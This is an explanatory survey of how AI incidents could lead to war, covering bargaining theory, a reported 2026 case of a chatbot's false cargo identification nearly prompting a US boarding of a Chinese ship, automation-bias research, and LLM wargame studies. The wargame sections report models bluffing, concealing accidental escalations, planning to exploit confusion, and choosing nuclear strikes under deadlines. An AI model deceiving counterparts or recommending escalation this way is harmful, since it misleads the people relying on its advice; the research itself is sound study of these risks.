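# How an AI incident could lead to armed conflict, and what would stop it

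## What turns an AI incident into an armed conflict?

An artificial intelligence (AI) incident is an event in which developing or using an AI system causes harm or nearly does. Armed forces, companies, governments and laboratories now use AI for work that can hurt people in other countries when it goes wrong. Most incidents have nothing to do with war, but researchers in international security worry about the few in which one state believes that another has attacked it, or is about to, and acts on that belief.

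*Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (2023) describes military uses of AI that range from logistics and intelligence analysis to missile warning and self-driving vehicles. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke expect many near-term uses to be mundane, such as predicting when equipment needs repair, and they see the gravest danger in combining AI with nuclear weapons. But an AI system outside the military, at a bank, a port or a biology laboratory, can also do something that a foreign government takes for an attack.

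### Causes of an incident, and what counts as armed conflict

Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to do harm. For example, a militant group might fabricate a video of a general announcing a missile launch and release it during a border crisis.

An AI error is a false or faulty output that results neither from anyone's intent to cause harm nor from the system pursuing an aim of its own. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) gives the example of conflict-prediction software that wrongly warns of an imminent attack.

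A misaligned AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and operators did not intend. Suppose a shipping firm tells an AI agent (a system that acts over many steps, for instance by running software) to cut its delays, and the agent breaks into a foreign port's booking system to move the firm's cargo up the queue. The agent has met its target in a way nobody authorised, but it has not malfunctioned in any ordinary sense. Maas and colleagues point out that existing machine-learning systems often reach their stated goals in unintended and sometimes hazardous ways.

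The differences between these causes matter a great deal to an engineer, and later to a court. But on the first morning the causes may all look the same to the port's government, because in each case the cranes have stopped and the intrusion came from abroad.

Armed conflict means fighting between the armed forces of two or more states, and even a single exchange of fire counts. War is armed conflict that is sustained and large-scale. Stealing data, imposing sanctions and expelling diplomats are hostile acts, but without armed force they are not armed conflict.

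### The five links

Between the stopped cranes and the first shot, several things have to happen:

1. An incident occurs.
2. A state perceives it, meaning that officials notice the harm and treat it as a matter of national security.
3. The state attributes it: officials decide who did it and whether a government gave the order.
4. The state responds, perhaps with a protest, sanctions, a counter-intrusion, a mobilisation or a strike.
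5. The other side answers.

An incident leads to war only if every link in the chain occurs. If the port's technicians restore the bookings and blame a software bug, the chain ends at the second link. If investigators trace the intrusion to the shipping firm and believe that it acted without its government, the matter becomes a legal dispute. If the port's government blames the firm's government but only protests, or strikes a minor target and gets no reply, there may be a dangerous week but no war. Each government acts on what its officials believe, so a mistaken attribution can escalate a crisis as easily as a correct one.

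History gives some reason to think that the later steps from an incident to armed conflict often don't happen. Lin-Greenberg (2024), in *Wars are not accidents*, argues that inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have begun without leaders' authorisation. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane, and American leaders held off retaliating. In January 2024 a drone strike by an Iranian-backed group killed three American soldiers without starting a war between Washington and Tehran. Iran's large missile and drone attack on Israel that April had not led to full-scale conflict by the time he wrote in October. These cases are only partly reassuring, because the victims in each knew roughly who had fired, and so whom to threaten and whom to talk to. The victims of an AI incident may not know this.

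An incident can also begin in one system and spread to another. Clarke and Whittlestone describe several starting points. In the military system, automated border patrols could fire on each other by accident. In the economy, states may come to fight over data centres and semiconductor plants, or be tempted to attack them because hitting a few buildings would do so much damage. In science, AI could make it easier to engineer a dangerous pathogen, and rivals could easily blame each other for an outbreak of unknown origin.

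Disinformation can help turn an incident into an armed conflict by inflaming domestic politics. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argues that this happened after a terrorist attack in Kashmir in 2019, during a heated Indian election. Disinformation spread through social media and inflamed the rhetoric that, in his account, led to Indian military retaliation against Pakistan. Johnson does not attribute the falsehoods to AI, and it is hard to say how much they added to a crisis that began with real deaths.

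### How a confrontation gets worse

Researchers who study war call this kind of worsening "escalation". *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) uses a standard definition: a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. For example, in 1995 NATO planners in Bosnia fired cruise missiles at an air-defence target because those missiles suited the job, but Serb leaders, who had not faced them before in that conflict, saw their use as a major escalation.

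Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state acts on purpose but does not expect the other side to see the act as escalation. In deliberate escalation, which is more familiar, leaders know that they are crossing a line and expect to gain by it, as Germany's leaders did when they began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. Accidental escalation starts with an event that no leader in charge ordered. For example, on 24 August 1940 a few German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

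As the bombing of London shows, one crisis can involve more than one of these. An AI agent's unauthorised break-in would be an accident for the side it came from, but the victim's reprisal would be deliberate. Johnson adds catalytic escalation, in which a third party sets two rivals against each other. In his example, outsiders attack a state's nuclear command network under a false flag, and the state mistakes the intrusion for the start of a rival's first strike.

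Deliberate, accidental and inadvertent escalation call for different remedies. A threat of punishment may deter a leader who is considering a deliberate step. It does nothing to prevent accidents, which requires reliable equipment and tight control of one's own forces. It also does little to prevent inadvertent escalation, because the leader does not know that the step crosses a line. The other side has to explain where the line is, and governments are often reluctant to do so because explaining a fear may mean admitting a weakness.

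The best-known image of escalation is the 44-rung ladder that Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, described in the 1960s. It ran from "subcrisis manoeuvring" to "spasm or insensate war". Kahn placed firebreaks between some rungs. These barriers were largely psychological, and the most important one separated conventional from nuclear weapons. The image is imperfect, because states can skip rungs, climb down or escalate by accident, and two rivals may believe they are on different rungs. *Back to the Brink*, from HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, adds sidesteps, in which a crisis can spread to another place or domain without first growing more violent. For example, a government might answer a computer intrusion by seizing a ship.

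Johnson argues that AI adds new rungs and shortcuts to the escalation ladder, and makes it easier for a state to misjudge which rung its rival is on. This is plausible, since states haven't agreed where, say, an AI agent found inside a military supply network belongs on the ladder. But his case rests on older theory, and he concedes in his Modern War Institute essay that the effect of AI-assisted deception in a nuclear crisis remains untested.

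### Why defensive acts look like attacks

The older theory begins with the security dilemma. The political scientist Robert Jervis observed that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Its neighbours cannot easily tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, so they assume the worst and arm in turn. For example, a state may want an AI submarine-tracking system only for warning, but a rival whose nuclear deterrent depends on hidden submarines will see a tool for destroying that deterrent.

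Barry Posen of MIT made the dilemma central to his theory of nuclear escalation. He named two further causes, the "fog of war" (the confusion in which commanders gather and pass on information) and military doctrine that favours attack. In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), he argued that nuclear escalation could grow naturally out of conventional fighting, without a mindless accident or any leader preferring nuclear war. His main case was a war between NATO and the Soviet bloc, in which NATO would have had ordinary military reasons to destroy Soviet air-defence radars and hunt Soviet missile submarines. Losing both its warning system and its means of retaliation, Moscow might have feared a disabling nuclear strike and used its nuclear weapons while it still had them.

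This mechanism has persisted since the Cold War. Luxembourg Forum's *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation* notes that in 2019 the US Defense Department acknowledged a similar risk with China, where attacks on the command centres of conventional missile forces could inadvertently degrade control of nuclear ones. An AI incident could do the same, because an agent that entered such a network would threaten nuclear forces whether or not anyone had chosen that target. AI may also add to the confusion with forged reports, and Johnson expects it to give leaders less time to tell true reports from false ones.

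Posen's theory, however, is about whether a war that has already begun will turn nuclear. In such a war, forces are moving and leaders expect the worst. A government that discovers a strange intrusion in peacetime is in a much calmer position, and a theory of how wars grow cannot by itself explain why an AI incident would start one.

### Why rivals fight when a deal would be cheaper

A bargaining model is the most useful tool for answering this question. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from the puzzle that governments fight even though war is costly. Two governments that can foresee a war's likely result should both prefer to agree on something close to that result and avoid the cost of fighting. An explanation of war therefore has to show what prevented the agreement. An AI incident is at first a grievance, and a grievance alone does not explain why the governments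 failed to agree.

States A and B can divide a prize worth 1, such as a disputed territory, or fight a war in which the winner takes all of it. A would win with probability *p*. War would also cause losses of *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. Fighting is therefore worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A, so A will accept no less than that in a deal. Fighting is worth 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B, so B will let A have up to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

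Let A's chance of winning be 0.6 and let war cost each side 0.1. A will accept no less than 0.5, and B will concede as much as 0.7. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than fighting. The width of this bargaining range, 0.2, is exactly the sum of the two costs. (The model assumes that neither state likes gambling for its own sake.)

Now suppose a faulty AI assessment persuades A's leaders that their chance of winning is 0.9. They demand at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. B still puts A's chance at 0.6, so it concedes at most 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. No deal is acceptable to both sides, although the armies and the territory are unchanged.

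The range of splits both sides would accept disappears only when A's overestimate exceeds their combined costs of war, here 0.2. If the software had put A's chance at 0.75, A would have accepted 0.65, leaving the splits between 0.65 and 0.7 acceptable to both. If war had cost each side 0.3, they could have agreed on any split from 0.6 to 0.9, even with A believing its chance was 0.9. Fearon measures these costs relative to the value of what is in dispute, so they are large when the stakes are small. A quarrel over a port's booking system alone therefore leaves a very wide range. In this model, an incident is more worrying when it occurs during an existing dispute over something both sides value highly.

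An assessment can correctly estimate a rival's strength but misjudge its willingness to fight. If A's chance of winning is still 0.6, but A does not know whether war would cost B 0.1 or 0.3, then the most B will concede is either 0.7 or 0.9. A is sure to get 0.7 if it demands that much. Compared with that safe demand, demanding 0.9 gains A 0.2 if B is unwilling to fight and loses it 0.2 if B is willing, because war is worth only 0.5 to A. The larger demand is therefore A's better choice whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to give in. Software that overestimates that likelihood could lead even a rational government to risk war.

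B may well tell A that A's software is wrong, but A has good reason not to listen, since a weak B would say the same. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Such warnings had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Offering proof can also be difficult, because it can give away a military advantage. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his own side's chances at about even. Japan's estimate was better partly because it had superior intelligence, and revealing that intelligence would have given away the advantage. The same difficulty affects attribution. A government will deny an intrusion whether or not it ordered it, and an innocent government may be unwilling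 to open its secret networks to prove its innocence.

Fearon would not strictly count the faulty AI assessment as a case of fully rational war. Rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate, and he attributes disagreements that come from poor handling of a complex problem to "bounded rationality". The deal is lost either way, but the remedies differ, because better testing of the software might correct A's mistake but would not remove B's incentive to bluff.

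Besides creating false beliefs, AI can prevent a deal when one state cannot trust the other to keep its word. B might promise that its agents will stay out of A's networks, or that it will never exploit a coming lead in AI. If A cannot check the promise, and B would gain later by breaking it, a bargain that suits both today may be worthless to A. Fearon traces preventive war, which a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later, to this commitment problem. He also considers a third explanation, that the disputed prize cannot be divided, but finds it less convincing. Powell (2006) argues that such cases are also commitment problems.

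War is not certain even when there is no deal. Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), a reply to Fearon, that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is much like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If he is right, two AI incidents that look identical beforehand could end quite differently.

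## How can false AI-made intelligence start a military operation?

In the bargaining model, a faulty AI assessment made one government too confident of winning a war. False information can also prompt armed forces to act. In spring 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. A chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN broke the story on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

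### From a cargo list to a boarding party

The original intelligence came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii and concerned the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (a summary of CNN's reporting), an analyst at Special Operations Command gave this material to a chatbot. The chatbot combined it with public information and classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and gave the wrong answer about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

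The military made plans to intercept the ship. Armed personnel prepared to board, and aircraft took off. Officials looked more closely at the report only shortly before the operation, for reasons that are unclear. They then discovered how the analyst had produced it and found the mistake.

Almost all of this rests on people whom CNN did not name, and they did not all vouch for the same things. The technology site Slashdot reproduced much of CNN's text in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), including the number of sources for each claim:

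| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were in the air | One of those two, and one other source |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |

The more dramatic claims have weaker support. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. That distinction may matter less than it seems, since a former senior official described the government's tools as mostly copies of commercial ones.

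Dozens of headlines followed, but the articles repeat CNN's report without confirming it. Some also exaggerated it. Ynetnews attributed the details about boarding and aircraft to all four sources, and TechRadar wrote in a headline that the ship carried "nuclear arms", although the faulty report had claimed only components.

The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. A defence official later told The Daily Beast, for its article *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning" and remains committed to "rigorous verification" of intelligence. That statement neither confirms nor denies the story. Four people agree that the military planned an interception, which is decent evidence for the core of the account, but officials who dislike the rush to adopt AI would have a motive to exaggerate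 the danger.

### Was it nearly a war?

Boarding a merchant ship is a hostile act, but it is not yet fighting between armed forces. The episode could have become an armed conflict only if someone had resisted the boarding party with force or Beijing had responded with force later. No public information shows how likely either was.

An older case suggests that a false report about a Chinese cargo need not end in shooting. In 1993 American officials believed that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. US forces shadowed the ship for weeks while the two governments argued. Beijing then agreed to an inspection at the Saudi port of Dammam, which found no such chemicals. The affair left lasting resentment in China, but it ended peacefully, partly because there was time to argue and because opening the containers could settle the question. In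 2026, by contrast, the United States was already fighting a war in the region, and its forces had reportedly come much closer to boarding.

The ship case also differs from the stopped cranes in the first section, where a government had to work out who had harmed it. Here the incident, the alarm and the blame all arose inside the US government, which was about to respond to something nobody had done. China's leaders would first have seen an American boarding party, and they would reasonably have concluded, correctly, that the boarding was deliberate. If Washington had then explained that a chatbot had misread a cargo list, Beijing would have faced the problem Fearon describes, because a government that had wanted to seize the ship all along could have offered the same excuse.

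### An AI error, carelessly used

The chatbot's answer was what engineers call a hallucination, AI output that sounds credible but is false. It became dangerous only because the analyst passed it on without adequately checking it against the evidence. If the analyst had compared the answer with the manifest, the mistake might have wasted only ten minutes.

CNN's sources described a blunder, and none is reported to have said the analyst meant harm, so the case does not count as misuse. The case would look worse if the analyst had known the identification was doubtful, but that is also unclear.

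The mistake was not misalignment in the strict sense either, because there is no sign that the chatbot was pursuing an aim of its own. Some researchers use the word more broadly, for any gap between what a system does and what its users want. That definition would cover a chatbot that states guesses as confidently as facts, but it would also cover a lot of ordinary bad software. The narrow sense is more useful here because the two problems need different remedies. Checking the answer against its sources would have caught this mistake, but a system pursuing its own aim might produce false sources as well.

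As far as anyone has reported, the chatbot supplied only the false fact, and people decided to intercept the ship. Language models can also recommend a course of action, which raises separate problems.

### Why nobody caught it sooner

Military readers trust a standard intelligence report because its format normally means that a trained person has weighed the sources. In this case, software produced a report in that format without weighing the sources. If the analyst had forwarded the chatbot's raw answer, somebody would probably have asked where it came from. The secret material also made the claim harder to challenge, since readers who believe a finding rests on intercepted signals may hesitate to dispute it if they haven't seen the signals.

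Later readers of the report probably assumed that an earlier one had checked it. This is an inference, since there is no public information about which checks the report went through, according to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, but the failure is familiar in large organisations. Suppose that three officials would each catch half of all errors by going back to the original material. If all three do so independently, one error in eight gets past them. If only the first does so and the other two trust the first, half of the errors get through, although three people have still approved the report.

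Urgency makes false intelligence more dangerous because officials may support an operation even if they think the report is probably wrong. A ship may reach port before a review is finished. Suppose officials think that letting a real nuclear shipment through would be nine times as harmful as boarding an innocent ship. If they have no time to check, they should board whenever they put the chance of a real shipment above 10%. When there is time, checking first is far better, because reading a manifest takes so little effort. Whether they should board without checking therefore depends largely on whether they are right that they cannot wait.

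The false report was also easier to believe because officials were already watching for nuclear material. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* points out that the war had begun over Washington's vow to keep nuclear weapons from Tehran. At a calmer time, a claim that a chatbot had found bomb parts in a cargo list might have seemed absurd to them.

### Experiments on trusting the machine

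Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested it in a security setting with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. Some then received a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little skill overrate themselves. Task difficulty and people's confidence in their own judgement also affected the results.

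This suggests that the riskiest user may be someone who is comfortable with a chatbot but has not learned how it fails. Several veteran intelligence officials similarly told CNN that younger analysts used to these tools may be more inclined to trust them. That is only their impression, and younger analysts might also know the tools' faults best.

People can perform worse with an automated aid than without one. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick showed this with a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments. When it failed to flag an event, they responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for participants who monitored the instruments without a computer.

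Chatbots seem to have a similar effect on reasoning. Defense One (2026) reported a Wharton School finding that people who use language models spend less and less time examining the results, which the researchers, Shaw and Nave, call "cognitive surrender". Shaw and Nave gave reasoning puzzles to 1,372 people across three experiments and secretly controlled whether the chatbot's answers were right. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 points when it was wrong, compared with people working alone. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after errors. Paying them for correct answers did not remove the effect.

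According to a Princeton paper that Defense One also described, chatbots that tend to agree with their users give them false confidence and keep them from changing the beliefs they started with. This would matter if the analyst already suspected a nuclear shipment and asked a leading question, but the wording of the question is not public.

The participants in these experiments were mostly students or members of the public, with little at stake. An intelligence analyst has training and colleagues, and knows that a mistake could get someone killed. The experiments also explain only part of what happened with the ship, because their participants knew when advice came from a machine. The analyst knew this too, but the officials who planned the operation apparently did not find out until the end. Automation bias may explain why the analyst believed the chatbot. The officials made the older mistake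 of trusting a colleague's report, and warning them about automation bias would have done little good unless someone had also told them that a chatbot was involved.

### The push for speed

In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued the Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* describes his order to make the department "AI-first" and to experiment with models from leading American companies. He planned to give AI tools to roughly three million military and civilian staff at every level of classification, with projects in intelligence, battle management and planning as well as office work. He also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. His memo stated that the department should treat the risks of moving too slowly as greater than the risks of imperfect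 alignment.

The case for haste is reasonable. American officials fear a war against China or another rival whose forces can analyse information and act on it faster than US forces can. People may also die if slow analysis delays a warning until after an attack. The demand for speed already existed by the time of the ship episode. Lyngaas reported for CNN, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, that the US military used AI more in the Iran war than in any earlier conflict, and commanders used it to sift satellite and signals data for possible targets.

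Officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how to verify AI-generated information before someone acts on it. They said that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools, under inconsistent instructions and safety standards. Veteran officials added that AI increases the pressure on analysts to publish quickly, and one source said it lets people reach a bad idea faster.

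Scale matters as much as speed. The department has said that more than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil, its generative AI platform, and wrote tens of millions of prompts in five months. If there were 20 million prompts, and only one answer in 100,000 contained a serious falsehood that ended up in a document somebody acted on, there would be 200 such documents. The error rate is invented, and most of the prompts presumably concerned routine work, but the example shows how a tool that is nearly always right can still regularly produce false reports.

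The strategy made analysts more likely to use chatbots, and made doing so more respectable, before there were any shared rules for checking the results. None of this proves that the strategy caused the ship episode, since the analyst might have turned to a chatbot anyway.

### A false alarm without AI

Armed forces had dangerous false alarms long before chatbots. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites signalled that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a command bunker near Moscow, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He correctly reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered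 the satellites' sensors.

Petrov told the journalist David Hoffman in 1999 that he had relied partly on a gut feeling, but he also had good reasons to doubt the warning. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he knew that the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it, and ground-based radar had picked up nothing. How close the world came to nuclear war that night is disputed. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that neither country would have decided to use nuclear weapons based on data from a single system. Russia has an interest in saying so, but Petrov was at least not the only barrier to a launch.

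His doubts depended on knowing that the alarm came from a machine and knowing some of that machine's weaknesses. The officials who received the ship report had neither advantage until they traced it back to the analyst. The Soviet alarm also looked odd, while the chatbot's answer was close to what American officials feared finding. Language models generate text that is likely to follow from what they have been given, so their mistakes tend to be plausible, and a gut feeling is less likely to catch them. Defense One also quoted a warning that experienced analysts may stop using the intuitive strategies that help them spot rare exceptions.

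On the other hand, Petrov had to answer almost at once, while the American officials had at least as long as it took to plan an interception and get aircraft into the air. They could also recheck the underlying intelligence, which their own government held throughout. But in 2026 the false report was examined only after it had passed through the system and set forces in motion, whereas in 1983 Petrov, whose job was to judge the warning, stopped it before it went any further.

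Both alarms are also unusual because somebody caught them. One of CNN's sources said the ship episode was not the only AI hallucination of its kind in the intelligence community. A false report about a Chinese ship attracts senior attention because a mistake could mean a crisis with Beijing. In a country already under attack, officials may not recheck a false report about a lorry or a warehouse before the strike, and afterwards there may be nobody who can show that the report was wrong.

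## Do language models recommend escalation?

The chatbot in the ship case supplied a false fact, and people decided what to do about it. Armed forces also want decision-support systems, which help with the decision itself by giving people assessments or options but leave the final choice to them. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) gives the example of a staff officer at US European Command who feeds a language model reports of Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. If such a system tended to recommend force, a state might respond more violently to an AI incident, and its rival might then do the same.

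Since 2024, researchers have tested whether language models recommend escalation by placing them in simulated crises and recording the actions named in their output. These actions often include threats and force, and in some games nuclear weapons, but the rates vary greatly with the design of the test.

### The first wargames

Much of the later work builds on a wargame that Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published in 2024. As Elbaum and Panter describe it, one model played all eight invented nations in each game, which covered 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation picked from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. A game could start in peace, with an invasion, or with a cyberattack. All five models tested escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Escalation came in sudden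 jumps, and the researchers found no pattern that would have predicted them.

GPT-4-Base, the model that escalated most, was also the only one not trained on human ratings of its answers. Such training may make models less likely to escalate, but one model is weak evidence. A few extreme moves could also produce a high average score, because a nuclear strike counted as 60 and an offer of peace talks as −2.

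Max Lamparth and colleagues, also in 2024, compared models with human national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' responses in this game could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed. Some later papers make the stronger claim that models are simply more warlike than people.

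Elbaum and Panter reran part of Rivera's game to see whether an ordinary user could make the models escalate less. They chose a hard case, a small Mistral model with little safety training, whose average escalation score was 6.37. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, cut the score to 3.33. Telling the model to write private notes about de-escalation before it acted cut the score to 2.76 and eliminated nuclear strikes. That instruction added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. Adding a short summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8%.

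Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment does show that Rivera's results were not a fixed property of the technology. But even with the best prompt, the games became more violent by the last day. The remedy is also 50 words of prompting, so it fails when somebody words the question badly, and other wording could probably make a model escalate more.

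### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, of King's College London, tested newer models in a longer and more complicated game. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash led two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in all.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one, so it could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

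In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. The rates below are shares of each model's 14 appearances, which include both sides of the game it played against itself.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat to destroy cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
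| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The first column probably overstates how often the models fired nuclear weapons. It includes every action that ranks at or above a limited nuclear strike, and two of the higher-ranking actions are threats against cities. Payne reports three cases in which a side made such a threat before anyone had fired a nuclear weapon. Counting by game also gives a higher rate than counting by decision. Before the final turn of each game, the models chose an action at this level 28 times, out of about 650 choices in the whole tournament. In a real crisis, one such choice could cause a catastrophe.

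Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level moves, a category that includes alerts and warnings. But escalation was not inevitable. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over an alliance, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini reached a threat to destroy cities within 16 turns.

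### What deadlines changed

Twelve of the games had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, and nine had none. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in one of its six appearances and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight appearances and won six. In one game, the side holding more territory after turn 15 would win a whole mining concession. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

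The average level of Claude's and Gemini's actions hardly changed under deadlines, so the deadline effect is mainly a finding about one model. The games with deadlines also had different stories, including one in which defeat meant the destruction of the government. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenarios' content.

These deadlines also differed from most real ones because the game ended when they expired. A model that fired a nuclear weapon on the last turn faced no retaliation and never had to govern the country afterwards. Officials deciding whether to board a Chinese ship before it reaches port have a deadline too, but they would still have to deal with China the next day.

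A model that recommends restraint in tests without time pressure may give quite different advice when a user writes that there is no time left. Anyone testing a model for crisis use should test it under both conditions.

### No concessions

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender and including a ceasefire proposal. No model chose one in any game. When the models de-escalated, they reduced the violence without giving anything up. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have made capitulation harder to learn than escalation, or that the models treat every concession as ruinous to their reputation.

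A simpler explanation is the game's rules. Territory decided the winner, and a side that conceded lost territory unless its opponent conceded more. The score did not reward peace or include deaths. In the bargaining model, both governments have a reason to settle because they lose something they value by fighting. Fighting in Payne's game did wear down each side's forces, but the rules did not reward a settlement that left both sides better off.

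The models also chose 45 times to return all their forces to their pre-crisis positions. Payne classes this as the status quo, but a government that had advanced across a border would probably see it as a withdrawal. His finding is therefore only that the models never chose an outcome worse than the one they started with.

### Accidents that looked like attacks

Payne also built accidents into the game. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the program would replace it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident learned that the action was unintended. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games.

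The program prompted the affected model to consider explaining what had happened, but no model told its opponent that a move had been unintended. Some planned to exploit the confusion. After one accident, Gemini wrote that it would use its new reputation for recklessness to secure its territorial gains.

Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. GPT-5.2's response to one of Claude's accidents cited its rival's "consistent escalation bias". Payne compares this with the well-known human error of explaining other people's actions by their character and overlooking their circumstances.

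In this game, however, a player who suspected that an escalation was deliberate would often have been right. If 10 in every 100 nuclear-level moves are accidents, and a rival deliberately goes further than it announced in half of the other 90, then 45 of the 55 moves that go beyond the announcement are deliberate. Claude's record was worse than this hypothetical rival's, with 70% of its moves in the middle of the escalation scale going further than it had announced. A government with such a record would have trouble convincing others that a genuine accident was one, even if it explained itself at once.

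In two games, the program simulated an accident that turned GPT-5.2's choice into all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and, in the other, several strikes that it described as limited to military targets. A few of the paper's footnotes wrongly describe all-out war as GPT-5.2's choice, but the main results and appendix attribute the final escalation to the accidents. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so in one game.

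### The same question, asked five times

Twenty-one games cannot show whether a model would give the same advice twice. Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, instead asked models short questions many times. International-relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, then put each one to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

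In one scenario, China and the United States are at war, and conventional Chinese strikes have destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal. This is close to the danger Posen described. The model acts as an adviser and must choose whether to recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

The share of escalation answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Almost all of these were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did. Random picking would have produced a nuclear option 40% of the time, so the models did tend to avoid nuclear options. Their tendency to avoid force in general was much weaker. Gemini, which recommended no escalation more often than any other model, still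 chose a threat or force in 42% of its answers. Some of these recommendations may be sensible for a country already under attack.

The answers also varied between runs. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in at least one run and a non-nuclear option in another. DeepSeek did this on 42% of the prompts and Gemini on 13%. The options appeared in a shuffled order each time, but the models showed only a slight preference for particular positions, so the order explains little of the disagreement.

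Jensen and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which allows a lot of random variation in the models' answers. Elbaum and Panter's results suggest that a lower temperature would make the advice more consistent. More consistent advice is not necessarily safer, since Gemini, the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, also recommended nuclear use most often.

### Which country, and in which words

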